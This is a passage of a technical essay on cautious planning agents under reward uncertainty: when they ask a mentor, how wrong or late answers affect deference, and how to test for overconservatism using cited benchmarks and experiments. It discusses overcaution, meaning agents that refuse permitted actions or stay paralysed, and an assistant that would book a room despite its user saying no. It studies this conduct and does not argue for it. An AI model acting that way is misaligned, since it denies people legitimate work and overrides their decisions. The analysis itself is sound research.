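A robot that chooses its question by information gain asks about h2, the possibility that the surface causes some wear. The answer has a 93 percent chance of being no, and the robot then still doesn't move, because h4 counts against the road. Ruling out h3 doesn't help either, unless the robot can choose at random between the road and the surface. Only if it asks about h4 will the robot move whatever the answer, although that question is the least informative of the three.

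A planner that maximises expected reward would ask about h3 instead. Without answers it would cross the surface, and h3 is the hypothesis that would make this disastrous. An answer about h4 wouldn't help because the planner would cross either way. Designers therefore need to consider how the agent will use the answers when they choose a method for selecting questions.

Designers can also use the earlier test of removing one hypothesis at a time to find what a paralysed agent should ask. If no single removal leads the agent to act, they can try removing groups, and the agent should ask about the smallest group whose removal does. If several groups are equally small, it can start with the one it is most likely to rule out.

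### Why a worst-case planner may refuse to ask

Suppose the surface is closed, so the delivery robot can only take the road or stay. Asking a person whether h4 is true takes some of their time, which lowers the robot's score by $c$ points. If h4 is false, the robot takes the road and scores $4-c$. If h4 is true, it stays and scores $-c$. The worst-case value of asking is therefore $-c$, below the 0 it gets by staying without asking. A strict worst-case planner won't ask, however small the penalty, even though there is a 99 percent chance that the answer would let it do its job.

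If the surface is open, the result depends on whether the robot trusts the answer. Under h4 the surface is a shortcut worth 10, so the robot has something useful to do after either answer. If the answer is certain to be correct, asking has a worst-case value of $4-c$, so the robot will ask if $c$ is below 4. If the robot also plans for a wrong answer, it must still consider that h4 might be true after hearing that it is false. It therefore stays put, and the worst-case value of asking is again $-c$.

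Knowing how often answers are wrong doesn't fully solve the problem. If 1 percent are wrong, the robot can plan to take the road after a no and the surface after a yes. Averaged over possible errors, this plan scores at least $2.96-c$ under every hypothesis, so the robot asks. But after a no, h4 still has a small probability, so under the worst-case criterion the robot now stays, losing $c$ for an answer it doesn't use.

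A credible set can prevent this. A "no" from a person with a 1 percent error rate reduces the probability of h4 from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. A robot whose credible set covers 99.9 percent of the posterior includes h4 before asking and drops it after hearing the answer, so it takes the road.

Planning for the worst case can make it best to ignore information. *When Ignorance is Bliss* examines a person who knows how probable each outcome is, but not how an observation relates to the outcomes. An action chosen without the observation has the same expected payoff whatever that relationship is. Using the observation to choose does worse under some possible relationship, so a person planning for the worst case ignores it. An agent that has no idea how its mentor's answers relate to its designers' wishes is in a similar position.

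In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage called the worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic" and "utterly untenable for statistics", since a person who followed it could choose to ignore even extensive evidence. He thought minimax regret avoided the problem. Parmigiani (1992) disputes this in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*. He considers decisions in which a person can gather evidence before choosing between two actions. He shows that for every such decision with at least three possible states of the world, some experiment makes the rule ultrapessimistic, whether it uses payoffs or regrets.

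Sadler (2012) defends minimax regret in *Minimax and the Value of Information*. In some cases no experiment has any value to a maximin agent, but one can always devise an experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. He adds that even an agent that maximises expected value would refuse to pay for some relevant experiments.

When the surface is closed, a minimax-regret delivery robot that doesn't ask takes the road, with a largest regret of 1. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it always makes the right choice, so its regret is just $c$, the reward it loses by asking. It will therefore ask if $c$ is below 1, whereas a maximin robot won't give up any reward to ask.

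Regret can also help an agent choose between questions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies it to a robot that already has a safe route and is looking for a better one. The robot may query the human once, about a limited number of items. Maximin would give it no guidance, because in the worst case the human forbids everything it asks about, which makes every question equally useless. Under minimax regret, the robot considers how far each question could fall short of the best alternative and asks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. In tests with ten carpets, this method helped most when many carpets mattered but the robot could ask about only a few.

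Designers who keep the worst-case criterion for actions should therefore give the agent a separate rule for asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks when the mentor might do better, and Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when a state is unfamiliar. Both can ask even when asking has a poor worst-case score. A simple rule for an agent prone to paralysis is to ask whenever it would choose the null action only because every other action does badly under at least one hypothesis.

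### Wrong, late and costly answers

An agent can also refuse to defer because it expects its mentor to make mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant maximises expected value, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If it asks and Alice always answers correctly, it books only when she wants the room, and the average rises to 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, obeying her is worth

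$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 45 + 0.1\,\varepsilon\cdot(-5) = 40.5 - 41\,\varepsilon$$

This is less than 40 if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 percent. Alice might be lying or mistaken about what she wants, or the assistant might mishear her. If the assistant didn't have to obey her, listening to her would never lower its expected value, but with an error rate of 2 percent the assistant would book the room even if she said no.

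The assistant has little to gain from asking because it is already 90 percent sure that Alice wants the room. The delivery robot has much more to gain from asking whether the surface would ruin it. If the robot maximises expected reward, acts on the answer and loses no reward by asking, the question is worth asking as long as fewer than about 29 percent of answers are wrong. Designers can tolerate a less reliable mentor when a correct answer would make a large difference.

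Mistakes by the mentor can also undermine the guarantees. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never does anything its mentor would never do. This gives no protection if the mentor might take the disastrous action. In Plaut and colleagues' work, low regret means only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor, even if the mentor does badly.

The form of a question affects how often people answer it wrongly. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take them. Letting the mentor choose the action is therefore safer than asking for approval of a complicated plan. Mindermann and colleagues note that a person may struggle to compare two reward functions that differ in many ways. They also designed questions that let the person adjust the weights of only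 a few features and see how the agent's behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks about one item at a time, such as whether it may move a particular box.

The mentor must also answer in time. Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues, assume that the mentor responds before the agent has to act. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 200 metres in the eight seconds its passenger takes to understand the road ahead and grip the wheel. An agent should therefore ask as soon as it predicts that no action will look safe, and it has to predict at least as far ahead as the mentor takes to respond.

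Each question also takes up someone's time, and Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown item as unbearably tedious for the user. Before adding questions, designers should check whether changing the planning rule would achieve the same thing. With the surface open, a reliable answer about h4 raises the paralysed robot's expected score from 0 to 4.06. But a robot that averages the worst 5 percent of its posterior takes the road without asking, for an expected score of 3.95. Asking adds only 0.11 points compared with changing the rule, so if the person's time is worth more than that, the designers should change the rule instead.

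## Testing whether caution has become a fault

Before designers make an agent less cautious, they need to know how much good its caution prevents. Many safety tests don't measure this, because they count only the harms that the agent avoids.

### Why counting avoided harms is not enough

In the Lavaland experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which a robot entered lava. A robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score on this measure. Lava was also the only terrain on the test maps that hadn't appeared on the training maps, so the experiment didn't test whether the robot would avoid new terrain that was useful.

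The robot also lost little by being cautious on these maps. In a preliminary comparison, the planner that did best scored routes relative to the average features of the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that a familiar route was usually available. The experiment fairly tested whether the robot could avoid lava that nobody had warned it about. To find out what the robot gave up by being cautious, they would have needed maps where the only way to the target crossed new but harmless ground.

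Many safety tests for agents built on language models can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything, because they measure only unsafe behaviour. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that 24 had this problem. They classified only one as explicitly testing whether agents refuse legitimate requests.

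*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 110 ordinary office tasks that leave room for a harmful mistake. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting about an employee's resignation without revealing the news on a shared calendar. An agent passes a task if all five of its attempts are free of unsafe actions, whether it finishes the job or stops to ask the user. GPT-6 Astra passed 72.7 percent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 37.3 percent, but an agent that always stopped to ask would pass them all. The researchers chose this rule because they were mainly interested in unsafe actions, and they don't count stopping as success. But readers can't tell from the pass rates alone whether the higher-scoring model has better judgment or just stops more often.

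### Choosing what to test

In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) check whether a scenario's rules permit each action that a user requests. Refusing a prohibited action counts as correct, and refusing a permitted one counts as an over-refusal. They also pair prohibited scenarios with "safe twins", matched versions in which the action is permitted. They point out that an agent that refuses every uncertain action may resist most attacks and still be unusable for legitimate work.

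A test of a worst-case planner can pair an unfamiliar thing that is useful with one that is harmful. For example, Alice could put both a pot of gold and lava on her robot's test map. The two should differ in something the robot can observe, such as temperature. If they look identical to the robot, no planner can tell them apart, and the test shows only whether the robot asks for help.

Each item also needs several trials, because a planner that draws new samples may accept an item once and refuse it the next time. In *BARC-Bench*, DeepSeek V4-Pro avoided unsafe actions in at least one of five attempts on 51.8 percent of tasks, but in all five on only 9.1 percent.

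### An example with 100 unfamiliar items

Suppose an agent meets 100 unfamiliar items. Accepting a useful one earns 10 points, accepting a harmful one loses 100, and refusing an item scores 0. If $k$ of the items are harmful, an agent that accepts everything scores

$$10\,(100-k) - 100\,k = 1000 - 110\,k$$

With 10 harmful items, accepting everything scores −100 and refusing everything scores 0, so refusing is the better of the two policies. With 2 harmful items, accepting everything scores 780, so refusing everything is overconservative. The two policies break even when about 9.1 percent of the items are harmful.

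Most real agents fall between these extremes. Suppose one accepts two thirds of the useful items and one fifth of the harmful ones. The table compares its average score with those of the two simple policies and a planner that knows the true reward.

| Harmful items | Accept all | Refuse all | This agent | Planner that knows the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 | 0 | 613 | 980 |
| 4 | 560 | 0 | 560 | 960 |
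| 10 | −100 | 0 | 400 | 900 |
| 30 | −2,300 | 0 | −133 | 700 |

The agent beats both simple policies when there are between 4 and 25 harmful items. With fewer than 4 it is overconservative, and with more than 25 it isn't cautious enough. The agent behaves the same way in every row, so testers can't judge its caution without estimating how common harmful items will be when it is deployed.

Test sets often contain a larger share of harmful items than the agent will meet after deployment, because testers want enough of them to measure. Testers should therefore report the acceptance rates for useful and harmful items separately, so that anyone can recalculate the score for a realistic mix. Testers also need many harmful items. If an agent refuses all 10 harmful items in a test, its true acceptance rate for such items could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it refuses all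 100, the upper limit is about 3 percent.

Designers may also disagree about how bad a harmful item is. Medical researchers face a similar disagreement when they assess a test for deciding who should have a biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a method that compares using such a test with giving every patient a biopsy and with giving none. It repeats the comparison for different views of how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer treats missing it as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it gives the most benefit across the range of reasonable views.

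The same calculation applies to the agent in the table. With 10 harmful items, the agent beats both simple policies if accepting a harmful item loses between 37.5 and 300 points. With only 2, its caution is worthwhile only if the loss is at least 204 points. The designers don't need to agree on an exact figure if their estimates all fall within the relevant range.

### Finding where the caution comes from

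Part of the agent's shortfall from a planner that knows the true reward comes from not knowing that reward, and part comes from caution. Designers need to separate the two to know what to change. Testers can do this by adding a planner that maximises expected reward using the same posterior as the agent. The gap between the two planners' scores is the loss from not knowing the reward. If the cautious agent scores lower than the added planner, the difference is the loss from its caution. If it scores higher, caution has improved its score.

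Testers should also run the null action in the simulator and record its actual score, instead of assuming that it is 0.

The next step is to rerun the test with different sample counts or probability thresholds. Suppose 10 of the 100 items are harmful, and the agent accepts 2 of them when it uses 10 samples but only 1 when it uses 100. The extra samples save 100 points. If they also reduce the number of useful items it accepts from 60 to 45, it loses 150 points and has become overconservative. If that number falls only to 55, it loses 50 points, so the extra caution is worthwhile.

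For every refusal, the agent should log the hypothesis that led to it, that hypothesis's probability, and how much lower the refused action scores than the null action under it. Testers can then remove that hypothesis and have the agent plan again to see whether it still refuses, because the most alarming hypothesis may not be the one causing the refusal, as in the delivery robot example.

The log can be used to choose a remedy. If one hypothesis rules out many useful items, asking the designers a single question may be enough to release them all. If nearly every useful item is ruled out by a different hypothesis, the agent is probably considering too wide a range of hypotheses. A planner that takes the minimum score at each step needs a log entry for each step, because the combination of low scores that stopped it may not match any one hypothesis in its set.

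Testers also need to count the agent's questions. An agent that asked about all 100 items and always got correct answers would choose as well as the fully informed planner, but it would take up a lot of someone's time. If testers deduct $c$ points for each question and 10 items are harmful, asking about everything scores $900-100c$, which beats the agent in the table when $c$ is less than 5. With 2 harmful items, accepting everything without asking scores higher than asking about everything when $c$ is more than 2. Vickers and colleagues describe a similar adjustment in medicine, which subtracts the burden of a diagnostic test from its benefit.

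### Liampas's experiment

Liampas compared cautious planners with both kinds of reference planner in a small simulated study. His robot moved around 12-by-12 grids with walls and one or more goals. The true reward was linear in the features of the squares, minus a small penalty for each step. The robot initially assigned equal probability to every possible reward function. It learned by asking a simulated human to choose between reward functions, as Mindermann and colleagues' agent did.

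Liampas tested four cautious planners, all of which scored one square at a time. Two used the lowest reward from 10 or 100 sampled lists of weights. The other two subtracted the variance, multiplied by 1 or 100, from the average reward.

He measured each planner's regret and variance. Regret was the true reward the planner lost compared with one that knew the true reward function. Variance was how much the reward for its chosen behaviour varied across weights sampled from the robot's posterior. The planner that subtracted the variance once did best of the four when he considered both measures together.

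While the robot was still unsure of the reward, even this planner had higher regret than one that maximised expected reward, though its variance was consistently lower. Its caution therefore reduced true reward on average in these grids. The extra regret disappeared abruptly once the robot was almost certain of the reward function, after which both planners performed optimally.

In the main set-up, the robot identified the reward function after six queries. The simulated human answered each query once for each of five grids, for a total of 30 answers. When each group contained ten grids, one query, with its 10 answers, was enough. Liampas also ran a version in which each new group of grids introduced features the robot had never seen. The robot then needed about 40 answers, and while it was most uncertain, the cautious planner's variance was about half that of the expected-reward planner.

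Liampas shows that two of the more extreme settings left the robot near its starting square. One planner used the worst of 100 samples, and the other multiplied the variance by 100. They took different routes, but neither went far because the penalty for uncertain squares outweighed the reward. He calls this failure "blindness to success", in which the agent values certainty so highly that it ignores its goal and stays in places it considers safe. But in a shorter account of the project, he describes a cautious planner that took a safer route and still reached a goal.

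Regret reveals excessive caution because it includes the reward that the robot failed to collect. Variance alone would not have revealed it, since a robot that stays in a few well-understood squares has low variance, and it would also score perfectly in Lavaland. But regret doesn't separate missed rewards from harm, and an average over many grids can hide a rare disaster. A fuller report would also count how often each planner entered a harmful square.

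The robot's recovery shows that answers to queries can remove this kind of caution. But the program asked its queries on a fixed schedule, and a strict worst-case planner that had to decide whether to ask might never have done so.

### Reporting reward and harm together

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) reports reward and harm separately. It studies agents that try to earn reward while keeping a measure of harm, such as harm from running into hazards, below a limit. A safety critic is a neural network that predicts the total harm an action will lead to. Some critics are designed to overestimate harm as a precaution, but this can make every action look about equally dangerous, leaving the agent with little guidance about which way is safer.

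The Uncertain Safety Critic overestimates cost mainly where the network is uncertain, and doubles the overestimation for actions whose predicted cost is above average. After each update, it also revises its least certain predictions using its confident cost predictions for similar actions. The table gives the average reward and cost for three kinds of critic on six simulated tasks.

| Task and cost limit | Standard critic: reward, cost | Conservative critic: reward, cost | Uncertain Safety Critic: reward, cost |
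|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

On FetchReach, a task with a robot arm, the conservative critic earned less reward than the standard one and had a higher cost. The results varied a lot between episodes, but if the difference is real, the extra caution was a fault however the designers weigh reward against cost. On CarGoal1, the three critics' results were so close that we can conclude little about any of them.

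CarButton2 is harder to judge. The Uncertain Safety Critic earned 5.21 more reward than the standard critic, but its cost was 2.28 higher. If the cost limit is strict, only the standard critic is acceptable. If the limit is only a guide, the extra reward justifies the extra cost as long as the designers would give up less than about 2.3 points of reward to avoid one unit of cost. The Uncertain Safety Critic had the highest reward of the three on four tasks, but its average cost was within the limit on only two.

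A single combined score would have hidden these choices. But the new critic wouldn't necessarily help the delivery robot, because the critic's uncertainty is about costs the agent can observe during training, not about what the designers want.

### When nobody knows the true reward

All these comparisons require someone to know which items are useful and which are harmful. In a simulation, the experimenter can look this up because they wrote the true reward function. Nobody can look it up after deployment, which is why the agent was cautious.

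An agent's own records aren't enough to tell whether it is too cautious, because they cover only the outcomes of options it accepted. Designers can ask people to review a random sample of refusals. The reviewers will catch mistakes such as refusing to take an ordinary road, but they may overlook the same dangers that the designers did. If Alice had never heard of lava, she might have marked her robot's refusal to cross it as overconservative.

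Simulations also tend to make learning look easier than it is. Liampas's robot had the true reward function among its hypotheses, and his program used that function to generate the simulated human's answers, allowing for some errors. He acknowledges that real people don't know the true function and would struggle to judge a candidate from its weights, so he suggests showing them the routes each candidate leads to. Testers can make a simulation more demanding by using several true reward functions, including some that the agent's hypotheses can't represent.

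Even careful labels contain mistakes. In *BARC-Bench*, a language model decided whether each attempt was safe. In a sample of 300 attempts, the model agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90 percent of the time. A few labelling errors can change whether accepting everything scores better than refusing everything. In the 100-item example, accepting everything scores 120 points when 8 items are harmful. If 2 of the items labelled useful are actually harmful too, it scores −100, and refusing everything is better.

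Testers can therefore report how many labels would have to be wrong to change their conclusion. If 2 of the 100 items are known to be harmful, refusing everything is overconservative unless at least 8 of the other 98 are harmful too. The designers may not know the true number, but they can usually say whether 8 of the 98 apparently useful items could plausibly be harmful. That probably isn't plausible for a kitchen robot trying new brands of flour, but it may well be for a laboratory robot mixing untested chemicals.
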